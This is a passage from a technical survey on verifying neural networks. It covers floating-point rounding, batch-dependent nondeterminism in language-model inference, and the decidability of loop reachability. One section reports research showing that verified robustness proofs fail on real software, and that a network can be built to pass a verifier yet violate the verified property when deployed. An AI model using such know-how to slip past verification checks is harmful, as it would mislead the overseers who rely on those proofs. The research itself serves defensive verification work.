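Manino and colleagues converted some of VNN-COMP's smaller problems into C code to test how well exact results carry over to 32-bit arithmetic. The exact-arithmetic tools had reported violations of 208 properties, and for 206 of these, at least one violation also occurred in the C code. For the properties that the tools had proved, there was no input to rerun, so they had to accept those results without checking them.

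## Which function the deployed network computes

Checking every input decides the properties of one specific function, but a file of weights may not determine which function the network computes. The file usually doesn't specify the order of the additions, and floating-point addition, unlike exact addition, can give different results in different orders. Two computers can therefore load the same file and compute different functions.

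### The order of additions

Take a neuron with three inputs, no bias, and the weights 10^8, 1 and −10^8. When all three inputs are 1, it has to add up its weights. Near 10^8, neighbouring values in the 32-bit format are 8 apart, so 10^8 + 1 rounds back to 10^8. There are three ways to compute the sum:

| Order | Result |
|---|---|
| (10^8 + 1) − 10^8 | 0 |
| 10^8 + (1 − 10^8) | 0 |
| (10^8 − 10^8) + 1 | 1 |

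The property "if every input is 1, the output is 1" holds for the third order and fails for the other two.

The difference is this large only because two huge numbers cancel. Reordering a sum usually changes only the last few bits, but it can produce many different results. Horace He's 2025 article for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gives an example with eight numbers whose exact sum is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different results, all within 10^−16 of zero. Ten numbers can be added in 34,459,425 ways.

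Alsmann and colleagues use a formal definition of a quantised network that specifies the number format, the rounding rule and the overflow rule. These determine the result of each addition and multiplication, but the result of adding more than two numbers can also depend on the order in which they are added.

The order of addition matters less for integers than for floating-point numbers. Wraparound arithmetic gives the same sum in every order, but saturating arithmetic can give different ones. In signed 8-bit saturating arithmetic, for example, (100 + 100) − 100 gives 27, while 100 + (100 − 100) gives 100. Quantised networks commonly add products of 8-bit integers in a 32-bit register, which can hold the sum of about 131,000 of them without overflowing. If no overflow occurs, every order gives the exact result.

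### Hardware, libraries, compilers and batch size

The fastest order of addition depends on the machine. A graphics processor (GPU) has many cores, so it often splits a long sum into pieces, adds up each piece on a different core and then combines the partial sums. A GPU with more cores may split the sum into more pieces.

Libraries also use different algorithms for the same layer. Winograd's method, for example, combines some inputs before multiplying them. This requires fewer multiplications but changes which intermediate results are rounded. A compiler may reorder additions if its settings allow, or merge a multiplication and an addition into one instruction that rounds once instead of twice. Manino and colleagues note that common file formats for exchanging networks, such as ONNX, leave out many of these details. The C language also doesn't specify the exact results of functions such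 as tanh, so they depend on the mathematical library.

The order of additions can even change between two runs on the same machine. Servers usually process inputs in batches, and the GPU's method depends on the batch size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a routine that adds four numbers a, b, c and d for each input. For one input, the routine splits the sum between two cores and computes (a + b) + (c + d). With four inputs, there is enough work for both cores without splitting any sum, so it computes ((a + b) + c) + d for each input.

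Suppose the numbers to be added are 10^8, 1, −10^8 and 1, whose exact sum is 2. In the 32-bit format, the computed sum is 0 when the input is processed alone and 1 when it shares the batch with three others. The person who sent the input can't see which of these happened.

### Proofs that fail on real software

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested whether proofs of robustness hold for the software that runs a network. They trained one small network to recognise handwritten digits and another to recognise objects in photographs. For each network, they chose 32 images around which MIPVerify, a solver that assumes exact arithmetic, had proved robustness. They then ran the same weights with five methods from the PyTorch library.

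The researchers dimmed each image until MIPVerify could only just prove robustness around it. They then used the solver to find the allowed change that came closest to altering the class, and added random changes to it, each at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ of the brightness range. The table shows for how many of the 32 images they found a violation that MIPVerify had ruled out.

| PyTorch method | Digits | Photographs |
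|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Ordinary processor, default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd's method | 7 | 25 |

In total, they found violations in 82 of 320 cases. In 18 of these, PyTorch misclassified the solver's own image before they made any random changes to it.

These figures don't measure how often such errors occur in normal use, because the researchers chose images at the edge of what MIPVerify could prove. MIPVerify itself also uses 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, so solver errors may cause some of the disagreements. Still, none of the 82 inputs should exist if the proofs cover the software.

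Jia and Rinard reject the remedy of claiming slightly less than was proved, such as robustness to changes of up to 0.09999 after a proof for 0.1, because nothing guarantees that the errors stay within that margin. The verifier CROWN has looser bounds, which happened to leave a margin. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images but for none of the dimmed ones. Jia and Rinard then built a network for which CROWN's proof was wrong under all five methods.

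A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) tested several leading verifiers designed to be sound for exact arithmetic and found that none was sound for deployed networks. Someone who knows where a network will run can design it to pass verification but violate the verified property in use. Making the verifier's own calculations more precise doesn't solve this, because it would still be checking the function the network computes in exact arithmetic instead of the one it computes when deployed.

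A sound method can miss a real output, as it can for the neuron with weights 10^8, 1 and −10^8. A careful verifier that uses interval arithmetic rounds the lower end of each range down and the upper end up. If it computes (10^8 + 1) − 10^8, it puts the first sum between 10^8 and 10^8 + 8 and the result between 0 and 8, which includes both possible outputs. If it computes (10^8 − 10^8) + 1, no step needs rounding, and the range contains only 1. That is correct in exact arithmetic, but a computer that uses the other order returns 0.

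A proof about exact arithmetic doesn't by itself cover the deployed function, because the deployed network rounds. Covering it requires either a second proof that rounding can't change the answer or a solver that models the machine's arithmetic.

### Eighty answers to one prompt

Small differences can matter a lot in language models. A language model scores every possible next token, and the software adds one token to the text and runs the model again. At temperature 0, the software always picks the highest-scoring token. This choice isn't random, so the same prompt should always give the same text.

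Thinking Machines Lab ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 on a large version of Qwen3, an open-weights model, generating 1,000 tokens each time. There were 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed in naming Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

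Some GPU routines add the cores' results as they arrive, so the order of addition is unpredictable. This is a common explanation for varying outputs, but the article argues that language models normally don't use these routines to generate text. In the article's test, one matrix multiplication repeated 1,000 times on a GPU gave results that were identical to the last bit. On a server, the batch size varies with how many other people are using it.

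*BlockLock* (2026) reports that a smaller Qwen3 model sometimes gave different answers at temperature 0 even when it processed the same prompt alone. PyTorch had chosen a routine whose results varied between runs, though the test did not show which step in the routine caused the variation.

In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) explain why the answers drift so far apart. A rounding difference changes the chosen token only when two tokens have almost the same score, which is rare. But once a token changes, the model is continuing a different text. They compared answers produced in varying batches with answers produced one at a time. In most cases, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, but almost none did after it.

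Different hardware can have a similar effect. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that, for one model running in the 16-bit format bfloat16, accuracy varied by up to 9% and response length by up to 9,000 tokens depending on the number and type of GPUs and the batch size.

### What a fixed order costs

The most direct fix is to make every routine add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, producing 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each took 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 seconds with the first reproducible version, and 42 seconds (about 62% longer than usual) with an improved one. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the developers of SGLang, a program for running language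 models, later reduced the extra time to about 34%.

This slowdown may affect everyone who shares a server. Gond and colleagues measured a server that produced 931 tokens a second for 11 requests. When one of the requests needed a reproducible answer, the whole batch had to use the slower routines, and the rate fell to 415. They propose to generate tokens at full speed, recompute them in groups of a fixed size, and discard everything after the first mismatch. The final text then depends only on the recomputation, whose order never changes. More than half of the requests finished with no tokens discarded.

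Zhao and colleagues keep most of the fast routines and hold the batch size constant instead. They process each prompt alone, then generate tokens in batches of that size, filling empty places with dummy inputs. This works because most routines use the same order for every input in a batch of a given size. Generating one token for each of 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds with the usual software, 88.4 with the same order for every batch size, and 32.6 with constant batches. *BlockLock* tested 1,316 configurations on single GPUs and found that answers agreed 100% of the time when methods of this kind were used, compared with 53% for ordinary batches.

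Zhao and colleagues prove a guarantee that applies only while the hardware, software, number format and division of work among GPUs stay the same. A software update may therefore change the function the network computes, even with the same weights.

Another repair makes the order of addition irrelevant, as wide registers do for integers. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting activations to multiples of a number s and weights to multiples of a number t. Every exact sum is then a multiple of s × t. If the rounding error in a sum is always less than half of s × t, rounding the result to the nearest multiple gives the exact sum, whatever the order. With s = t = 1/16, for example, every exact sum is a multiple of 1/256, so rounding to the nearest multiple removes any error below 1/512. The restriction may make the network less accurate, and Jia and Rinard note that researchers have studied such networks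 much less than ordinary ones.

### Checking the deployed software

If there are few enough inputs, the checker can run the deployed software on every input instead of modeling its arithmetic. Jia and Rinard recommend this for their aircraft networks with rounded inputs. If the target system computes the output for all 860,672 grid points, the check uses the same floating-point arithmetic as the aircraft.

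But the check must also run the software the way the aircraft does. Jia and Rinard ran the grid points in batches to save time, while an aircraft would probably process one input at a time. If the batch size changes the order of the additions, the scores in flight may differ slightly from the ones they checked, and where two advisories have nearly equal scores, the advice may differ too. Running the points one at a time would avoid this mismatch, and would still be practical with fewer than a million points.

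Networks with more inputs need a solver that follows the deployed software's order of operations. Szász and colleagues show that interval bounds are valid for the deployed network if they use that order and the network's precision and rounding rules. Jia and Rinard recommend that developers of verifiers state which implementations their results cover.

A proof about one implementation may be hard to transfer to another. Manino and colleagues cite a study in which software verifiers could not prove different matrix multiplication algorithms equivalent for arrays larger than 10 × 10 × 10. The check should also come after the network's last conversion. Alsmann and colleagues point out that developers who convert a trained network to a smaller number format often rescale its weights as well as rounding them, so the property has to hold for the converted network, regardless of how it relates to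 the original.

### Random choices

Above temperature 0, the software picks each token at random, favoring tokens with higher scores. The random numbers usually come from a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a long sequence. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so the network and the generator together compute a function of the prompt and the seed. The checker can therefore treat the seed as one more input.

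A seed fixes only the random choices. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes these from numerical differences, which can be prevented only by routines that compute in a fixed order. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) describes the same problem in text-to-image models, where the result can depend on the batch as well as the seed. Each request must also keep its own random numbers, so Zhao and colleagues attach the generator to the request rather than to its place in the batch, which may change while the server is processing the request.

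The property then becomes "for every allowed input and every seed, the output is acceptable". Checking this with a 32-bit seed takes 4.3 billion times as many runs. The checker can also count the bad seeds, so "at most one seed in a million gives a bad output" is decidable too. If the random numbers come from a physical source instead of a seed, each one can be treated as an input, as long as the software uses a limited number of them.

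Sometimes one run is enough to cover every seed. In exact arithmetic, every token has a nonzero probability, proportional to e raised to its score. The software normally subtracts the highest score from every score first to avoid overflow. In the 32-bit format, e^x rounds to zero when x is below about −104, so a token whose score is 110 below the highest gets a probability of exactly zero, and a correct sampler never picks it under any seed.

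### Several possible functions

A developer can't always fix the order, for example when customers run the network on many kinds of hardware. The checker can then treat the network as a set of functions, one for each way of running it, and require every function to have the property. Szász and colleagues define verification for deployed networks this way, requiring every possible output for each input to be acceptable. For the neuron above, the input (1, 1, 1) can produce 0 or 1, so "the output is at least 0" holds for that input, but "the output is 1" doesn't.

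When a property compares two runs, the checker has to compare every pair of functions as well as every pair of inputs, because the two runs may be on different machines. Suppose a network always outputs 0 on one machine and always outputs 1 on another. Each function is robust on its own, since changing the input never changes the output. But if the first machine gets the original input and the second gets a slightly altered copy, the outputs differ.

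If a server handles at most 256 inputs at once, and its routines add numbers in one fixed order for each batch size, a single pass computes one of at most 256 functions. If every order is possible, there are usually far too many functions to list, and there may be no quick way to find the worst case. Szász and colleagues show that adding the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't always give the lowest possible sum, and they suspect that finding the lowest is NP-hard.

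The verification problem stays decidable if the set of functions the deployed network might compute is finite and specified, because a program can run each function on every input. If the list is incomplete, a "yes" applies only to the functions on it. Even a list of every possible order of addition would omit Winograd's method, which computes different intermediate results, and a new version of a library may introduce an unlisted method.

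## Loops with a fixed amount of memory

The verification problem concerns a single pass, but many networks run in a loop, with each output becoming part of the next input. A language model does this whenever it writes more than one token. Safety remains decidable if the loop has a fixed amount of memory, even if it may run forever like the programs in Turing's theorem. Safety becomes undecidable only with exact numbers or with memory that can grow.

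### Why every run repeats itself

A loop's state is everything it carries from one step to the next. If the state takes up s bits, there are at most 2^s possible states. Suppose the next state depends only on the current one. After 2^s steps, the loop has gone through a sequence of 2^s + 1 states, counting the first, so at least one state must have appeared twice. From there it does what it did the first time, so it repeats the same cycle forever.

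The earlier network that computes ReLU(2a − b) in two bits can run in a loop if a second neuron copies b. The state (a, b) then becomes (b, ReLU(2a − b)). These are the runs that start at (1, 0):

| Step | Saturating | Wraparound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| 2 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 3) | (0, 0) |
| 4 | (3, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 5 | (0, 3) | (0, 0) |

The saturating loop alternates between (0, 3) and (3, 0) forever, while the wraparound loop stays at (0, 0). If reaching a 3 counts as a failure, the saturating loop is unsafe from this start and the wraparound loop is safe.

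Loop reachability is the problem of deciding whether a loop ever enters a bad state. For a single starting state, the checker runs the loop for 2^s − 1 steps and tests every state that occurs, which is enough because the loop reaches no new states after that.

Some loops need that many steps. A neuron that adds 1 to an unsigned 8-bit number with wraparound goes through all 256 values before it repeats. But many loops repeat much sooner, and the checker can detect this by running two copies of the loop, one at twice the speed of the other. When both are in the same state again, the faster copy has passed through every state the loop can reach.

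### Many starts and outside inputs

To check many starting states at once, the checker can work backwards. It begins with the set of bad states and keeps adding any state whose next state is already in the set, until there are no more to add. In the saturating example, the search begins with the seven states that contain a 3, leaving nine of the 16 to check. It adds (2, 0) and (2, 1), then (0, 2) and (1, 2), then (1, 0), and finally (0, 1). The loop is safe only from the remaining three states, (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), each of which leads back to itself. With wraparound arithmetic, (2, 1) is the only one of the nine that leads to a 3.

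Many loops also receive an outside input at each step, such as a sensor reading or a user's message. This adds arrows to the graph but no states. If the loop carries only a, and b comes from outside, the graph has four states with four arrows each. From a = 1, the saturating loop reaches 3 in two steps if b is 0 both times. From a = 0, it stays at 0 whatever the inputs are.

The search covers all of the infinitely many input sequences, because the shortest route to a bad state never repeats a state and so has at most 2^s − 1 steps.

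Varying batch sizes can also add arrows, since a different order of additions may lead from the same state to a different next state.

The state also has to include everything that affects later steps, such as the position of a pseudorandom generator. If the network keeps learning while it runs, the weights are part of the state too. With a fixed amount of memory, even the self-modifying systems that concern Gumbau Mezquita can take on only finitely many structures, and loop reachability covers them all.

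### Counting the states

A loop that carries three unsigned 8-bit numbers has 256³ = 16,777,216 states, few enough for a laptop to search them all. Computing every next state takes 17 seconds, even at only a million runs a second. Storing the results takes about 50 megabytes, and marking which states the search has visited takes another 2. If the loop also reads an 8-bit outside input at each step, the number of runs rises to 4.3 billion, which would take 72 minutes at the same speed.

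Language models have far more states. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context of at most 100,000 tokens, and the software drops the oldest token when the context is full. The model then has about 10^500,000 possible contexts, although storing one takes only about 200 kilobytes.

*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) describes such a model as a finite-state Markov chain, a system whose probability of moving to each state depends only on its current state. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) uses the same description and pads short contexts with a "null" token. It suggests that the number of useful contexts is much smaller than the number of possible ones, because only a few words can sensibly follow any given text. Even with only ten choices for each token after the first, there would be about 10^100,004 contexts. A safety check must also cover nonsensical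 text, because a user may type it.

At temperature 0, with no further input from the user and the same arithmetic at every step, such a model must eventually repeat itself or stop. The repeated-state argument shows only that this happens within about 10^500,000 tokens.

### Properties of endless runs

Some requirements apply to an endless run. "The loop never enters a bad state" is an "always" property, and "the loop returns to its resting state" is an "eventually" property. Watching a run for a limited time can refute an "eventually" property only if a state repeats, because otherwise the event may still happen later. A loop that returns to an earlier state without outside input will repeat the same cycle forever, so if the event has not happened by then, it never will.

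When a loop takes outside inputs, an "eventually" property fails if some sequence of inputs prevents the event forever. To check for this, the checker removes every state in which the event happens and looks for a cycle that the loop can still reach. For the loop that carries only a, the property "starting from a = 1, a eventually becomes 0" fails because an input of b = 1 at every step keeps a at 1. If b is always at least 2, the property holds because a becomes 0 at the first step.

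Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced to computer science in 1977, combines such requirements using "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". For example, it can express "after every alarm, the system eventually resets". To check a formula, the checker builds a finite-state machine that recognises the runs that violate it, then runs this machine alongside the loop. The combined system has finitely many states, so the checker can again search for a reachable cycle that represents a violation.

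Whether a loop eventually stops is itself an "eventually" property, so the halting problem is decidable for loops with a fixed amount of memory.

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a list of stored numbers after each item. A finite automaton is a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads symbols, and accepts or rejects the sequence depending on its final state. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, point out that a recurrent network storing D numbers of k bits each is a finite automaton with 2^(kD) states. A network that stores a hundred 16-bit numbers has 2^1600 states, more than 10^481.

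According to *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022), researchers formalised finite automata in the 1950s partly to model early neural networks. The neurons in those networks output only 0 or 1. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) credits Warren McCulloch and Stephen Kleene with early proofs that such networks can implement finite automata.

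A finite-precision recurrent network is a finite automaton, so one algorithm can decide whether any two such networks accept the same sequences. It searches for a pair of states that the two networks can reach on the same input, where one accepts and the other rejects. For recurrent language models without a limit on precision, *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* describes equivalence as undecidable.

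Some newer language models are also recurrent. In a state-space model, each layer multiplies its stored numbers by a matrix and adds a term that depends on the current token. Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, study the problem of deciding whether some input sequence makes such a model accept. They prove that when the number of bits is fixed, a model that accepts at least one sequence accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the size of the model. They conclude that the problem is in PSPACE in this case.

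They also prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete for models with diagonal matrices that can depend on the token. The proof turns any LTL formula about finite sequences into a model that accepts some sequence exactly when the formula can be true. For models that use the same matrix at every step, they prove only that the problem is in PSPACE, so it may be easier.

### How much memory the checker needs

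A graph search has to record the states it has visited, and storing that record is impossible if there are 2^1600 of them. But the checker doesn't need to store the graph itself, because it can run the network to compute any arrow when needed.

Graph theorists call such a description succinct. Galperin and Wigderson's *Succinct representations of graphs* (1983) showed that many simple questions about graphs become NP-hard when the graph is given this way. *A Survey of the Complexity of Succinctly Encoded Problems* (2016) explains the proof for one such question, whether a graph has any edges. For any circuit C, we can describe a graph in which one fixed point is joined to point y exactly when C outputs 1 on y. The graph has an edge only if some input makes C output 1, and deciding this is NP-hard.

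To decide loop reachability, the checker must find a whole route rather than a single edge. If there is one starting state and no outside input, it can simulate the loop while storing only the current state and a step counter, which together take about 2s bits. If there are many starting states, it tries each in turn.

With outside inputs, a nondeterministic algorithm can guess each input and still store only one state and a counter. Walter Savitch showed in 1970 how to replace the guesses with a systematic search. To decide whether a route of at most 2^k steps leads from x to y, the checker tries every state as a midpoint. For each one, it checks for a route of at most 2^(k−1) steps from x to the midpoint, then reuses the same memory to check for one from the midpoint to y. Each of the s levels of halving stores only a few states, so the memory is roughly proportional to s², which puts loop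 reachability in PSPACE.

Saving memory this way can take an enormous amount of time. For a state of three 8-bit numbers, or 24 bits, each level tries 2^24 midpoints with two halves each, so 24 levels can take 2^600 runs. The ordinary search is much faster because it stores what it has already found.

### Turning a tape machine into a network

Loop reachability is also PSPACE-hard. The proof starts from a Turing machine with a fixed length of tape, such as a linear bounded automaton, whose tape is only as long as its input. At each step, the machine reads the symbol in one cell. Depending on that symbol and its control state, it writes a new symbol, changes its control state and moves one cell left or right.

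*Notes on Complexity Theory* (Katz, 2011) defines a configuration as all the information needed to describe the machine at one instant. A machine with ten control states, two symbols and 100 cells has 10 × 100 × 2^100 configurations, or about 10^33. A small network can compute the next configuration from any of them.

The network stores a configuration as zeros and ones. For each cell, t_a is 1 if the cell contains symbol a, and h_q is 1 if the machine is at that cell in control state q. The hidden layer has two kinds of neuron:

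- For each cell and each pair of q and a, a neuron computes ReLU(h_q + t_a − 1). It outputs 1 if the machine is at that cell, in control state q, reading a.
- For each cell and symbol, a neuron computes ReLU(t_a − H), where H is the sum of the cell's h values. It outputs 1 if the cell contains a and the machine is somewhere else, so the symbol stays the same.

The output layer adds up the outputs of the neurons that set each new value. If the rule for q and a is to write c, move right and enter control state r, the neuron for that rule sets t_c to 1 in the same cell and h_r to 1 in the next cell. At most one neuron sets any given value, so every output is again 0 or 1. Three-bit arithmetic is enough for a tape of any length.

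The example machine needs 22 neurons per cell, or 2,200 in total. Each pass of the network simulates one step of the machine. We call a state of the loop bad if it represents the machine in its accepting control state, so the loop reaches a bad state exactly when the machine accepts. Every problem in PSPACE can be stated as whether some such machine with a tape of polynomial length accepts, which completes the proof.

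Alsmann and colleagues showed that the violating input is a short certificate for a single pass. In a loop with s bits of memory, the bad state may be 2^s − 1 steps away from a known start, so confirming a violation can take exponentially long.

Limiting the number of steps reduces the difficulty. Bournez and colleagues note that running a network k times is the same as running k stacked copies of it once. To check the first hundred steps, a solver can treat a hundred copies as one deep network.

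Another way to prove that the loop never reaches a bad state is to find a set of states that includes every starting state and no bad state, and that the loop can never leave. It is enough to check single passes, because if no single pass from a state in the set leads outside it, no run of any length can. In the example with outside inputs, the set containing only a = 0 works, and four passes are enough to check it. In larger networks, such a set may be hard to find or describe.

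### Computers as finite-state machines

The repeated-state argument applies to any program on a computer with a fixed amount of memory. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has about 10^41,000,000,000 possible states. Because that number is finite, an algorithm can in principle decide whether any given program on the laptop will finish.

This doesn't contradict Turing's theorem. Turing assumed that a halting checker exists and built a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The simulation method needs memory for both the state and the counter, so a program that contained it would need more memory than any machine it can check, and the contradiction would not arise.

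In his 1967 book *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines*, Marvin Minsky noted that any finite-state machine left to itself eventually falls into "a perfectly periodic repetitive pattern". But he warned that arguments based chiefly on "mere finiteness" may not have much significance, because the number of states can be so large. His example was a computer with a million two-state parts, which has 2^1,000,000 states, a number with about 300,000 digits. Even if the computer ran at the frequency of cosmic rays, going through them all would take incomparably longer than the evolution of galaxies.

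The language model has 10^500,000 contexts, far more than Minsky's computer has states. Even much smaller loops have too many states to search one at a time. Fifty 8-bit numbers have about 2.6 × 10^120 possible states, more than Lloyd's estimate of 10^120 operations for the whole universe.

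## Loops with exact numbers or memory that can grow

A loop with a fixed amount of memory must eventually return to an earlier state, so a checker can always decide whether the loop is safe. If the state can take infinitely many values, the loop may never return to an earlier one, and a checker that follows the run may never finish. Exact arithmetic makes this possible by letting a single number take infinitely many values. A loop can also have infinitely many states if it stores each number in a few bits but keeps adding more numbers, as a language model does when its text gets longer.

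### A network that counts

In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) prove that loop reachability is undecidable for ReLU networks in exact arithmetic, even with whole-number weights, three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers. They state the result for networks that control a plant, but the plant in their proof only passes the network's output back as its next input.

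The proof uses two-counter machines, which are programs with numbered lines and two counters that can each hold any whole number from 0 up. A line can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 (unless the counter is 0), jump to another line if a counter is 0, or stop. Minsky proved in his 1967 book that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program of this kind stops. Two counters are enough because one can store several numbers as exponents, such as a, b and c in 2^a × 3^b × 5^c, while the other provides working space for multiplying and dividing.

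Here is a small program:

| Line | Instruction |
|---|---|
| 0 | Add 1 to the first counter |
| 1 | If the first counter is 0, go to line 3 |
| 2 | If the second counter is 0, go to line 0 |
| 3 | Stop |

Both counters start at 0. The second stays at 0, so line 2 always leads back to line 0. The first is at least 1 whenever the program reaches line 1, so the program never stops.

The network's state is the line number p and the two counters, c and d. For each line ℓ except the last, the network has a group of neurons that first tests whether p = ℓ. It computes x = ReLU(p − ℓ + 1) and then a = ReLU(x − 2 × ReLU(x − 1)), which is 1 if p = ℓ and 0 if p is any other whole number. The group for line 0 then outputs p + a, c + a and d, which adds 1 to both the line number and the first counter if p = 0 and changes nothing otherwise. Subtraction uses ReLU(c − a), which stops at 0. For a jump, the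 network changes p using ReLU(a − c), which is 1 only if p = ℓ and the counter is 0.

All the groups run at once, and the output layer adds up their results. At each step, two of the example's three groups return the old values, so the output layer subtracts the old values twice. From the state (0, 5, 0), the group for line 0 gives (1, 6, 0) and the other two give (0, 5, 0). The sum is (1, 16, 0), and subtracting (0, 5, 0) twice leaves (1, 6, 0), the correct next state.

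The program stops exactly when p reaches the number of its last line. If we call the states where p has that value bad, an algorithm for loop reachability would decide whether any given two-counter machine stops, which no algorithm can do.

Schilling and Zimmermann also show that one hidden layer is enough if the network can have more inputs and outputs. This network takes seven passes to compute what the deeper network computes in one. An extra signal marks every seventh pass so that an unfinished calculation can't count as a bad state.

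A checker can still find any violation by running the loop from a single starting state and testing each state it reaches. It can also check all the starting states that satisfy a set of linear constraints, because a ReLU network turns such a region into finitely many regions of the same kind. But if the loop is safe, the search may never end.

### The same counters in 8 bits

Suppose the software stores p, c and d as unsigned 8-bit numbers between passes. On the 256th round of the example program, the first counter should go from 255 to 256. With wraparound it goes to 0, line 1 then jumps to line 3, and the loop enters a bad state after 767 passes, although the real program never enters one.

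With saturating arithmetic the counter stays at 255, and after 768 passes the loop returns to the state it was in three passes earlier, so a checker can conclude that it never stops. The real program never stops either, but a program that has to count higher than 255 might stop even though its saturating version doesn't.

A laptop can search every state of three 8-bit numbers, so it can decide loop reachability for any program in this format. Using more bits delays the rounding error but doesn't remove it. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, a counter that goes up by 1 cannot pass 16,777,216, because 16,777,217 rounds back to it.

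### A tape in the digits of one number

The counter network needs ever larger numbers. A network with exact numbers can also keep them between 0 and 1 and store more and more information in their digits.

Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag used this idea in the 1990s to show that recurrent networks can simulate Turing machines. Costa and Leong (2013), in *The ARNN model relativises P = NP and P ≠ NP*, describe the construction. The activation function σ leaves numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged, turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1. If the weights are whole numbers, every neuron outputs 0 or 1, so the network is a finite automaton. If they can be fractions, the networks are as powerful as Turing machines. (The counter network manages with whole-number weights only because ReLU has no upper limit.)

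The construction writes a string of bits as a number in base 4, with the digit 1 for each 0 and the digit 3 for each 1. The bits 101 become 0.313 in base 4, which is 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64. A few neurons can then use the number q as a stack:

| Operation | Formula | Result for q = 55/64 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the first bit | σ(4q − 2) | 1 |
| Remove the first bit, t | σ(4q − 2t − 1) | 7/16, the code for 01 |
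| Put a 0 in front | q/4 + 1/4 | 119/256, the code for 0101 |
| Put a 1 in front | q/4 + 3/4 | 247/256, the code for 1101 |

Two such numbers store a Turing machine's tape, one for the part to the left of the machine's head and one for the rest. To move the head, the network moves the first bit of one number to the front of the other.

Ordinary binary digits would not work, because the first digit changes from 0 to 1 at 1/2 and the output of a network that read it would have to jump there. ReLU networks compute continuous functions, which cannot jump, as Bournez, Cohen and Wurm explain in *A Universal Uniform Approximation Theorem for Neural Networks*. The base-4 code maps strings that begin with 0 to numbers between 1/4 and 1/2, and strings that begin with 1 to numbers between 3/4 and 1, so the network's output can rise gradually in the gap between them.

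Each symbol on the tape takes up two bits of the number. The 32-bit floating-point format has 24 significant bits, enough for a tape of twelve symbols. Reading along the tape multiplies the number, and any error in it, by 4 at each step. An error of 2^−24, about the size of a rounding error in that format, grows to 1 after twelve steps.

With arbitrary real weights, such a network could decide problems that no Turing machine can, because the infinitely many digits of one weight can contain all the answers. According to Costa and Leong, the logician Martin Davis objected that someone would first have to put those answers into the weight.

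### Four neurons and a limit on time

Bournez and colleagues use the same base-4 code in *Iterated Narrow Networks*. For any Turing machine, they build a ReLU network with at most four neurons per layer that simulates the machine when the network runs in a loop.

Two of the four numbers in the state store the tape and the control state, and another provides working space. The fourth flags starting states that are not valid codes. A verification question usually allows a whole box of starting states, and nearly all numbers in a box contain base-4 digits other than 1 and 3. Every continuous function from a box to the set of valid codes is constant, so the network can't convert these numbers to valid codes first. The fourth number starts at 0 and rises permanently above 0 as soon as the network reads an invalid digit. For example, 0.6 starts with the digit 2, and the test that Bournez and colleagues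 use gives it an error of 0.4. A state counts as bad only if the simulated machine has accepted and the fourth number is still 0.

How hard loop reachability is for these networks depends on the limit on the number of passes:

| Limit on the number of passes | Loop reachability |
|---|---|
| In unary (a limit of 1,000 takes 1,000 marks) | NP-complete |
| In binary (a limit of 1,000 takes 10 digits) | NEXPTIME-complete |
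| No limit | Undecidable |

If the limit on the number of steps is written in unary, the question is at least as long as the number of steps in the run, so a checker can confirm a violation quickly by repeating the run. A limit written in binary can be exponentially larger than the length of the question, and a starting input that violates the property may need as many digits as the machine can read within the limit. With no limit, the problem includes the halting problem.

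Allowing a tolerance made single-pass verification decidable for tanh and sigmoid networks, but it does not make these loops decidable. Bournez and colleagues prove that without a limit on passes, no algorithm can estimate the lowest output of such a loop to within any fixed error below 1/4. The loop still uses exact arithmetic, and their construction depends on multiplying by 4 at every step. They believe the problem becomes easier if no pass can increase the distance between two states, but they have not proved it.

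In finite precision, a state of four b-bit numbers has at most 2^(4b) values, so the third row of the table becomes decidable.

### Rice's theorem for recurrent networks

Dantsin and Wolpert (2024), in *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks*, prove a version of Rice's theorem for recurrent networks. No algorithm can decide, for every recurrent network, whether the function it computes has a given non-trivial property. One of their examples is robustness to small changes in the input.

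The theorem depends on its definition of a recurrent network. Each network has infinitely many registers, and each register can hold a whole number of any size. A fraction takes up three registers, for its sign, numerator and denominator. Precision and memory are therefore both unlimited. The networks can add vectors, multiply them by matrices and apply ReLU, but they can also add or subtract 1 and jump from one instruction to another. The proof relies on these last operations, which are enough by themselves to run any program. This makes the theorem weaker evidence about neural networks than the counter construction, in which the ReLU layers perform the whole computation.

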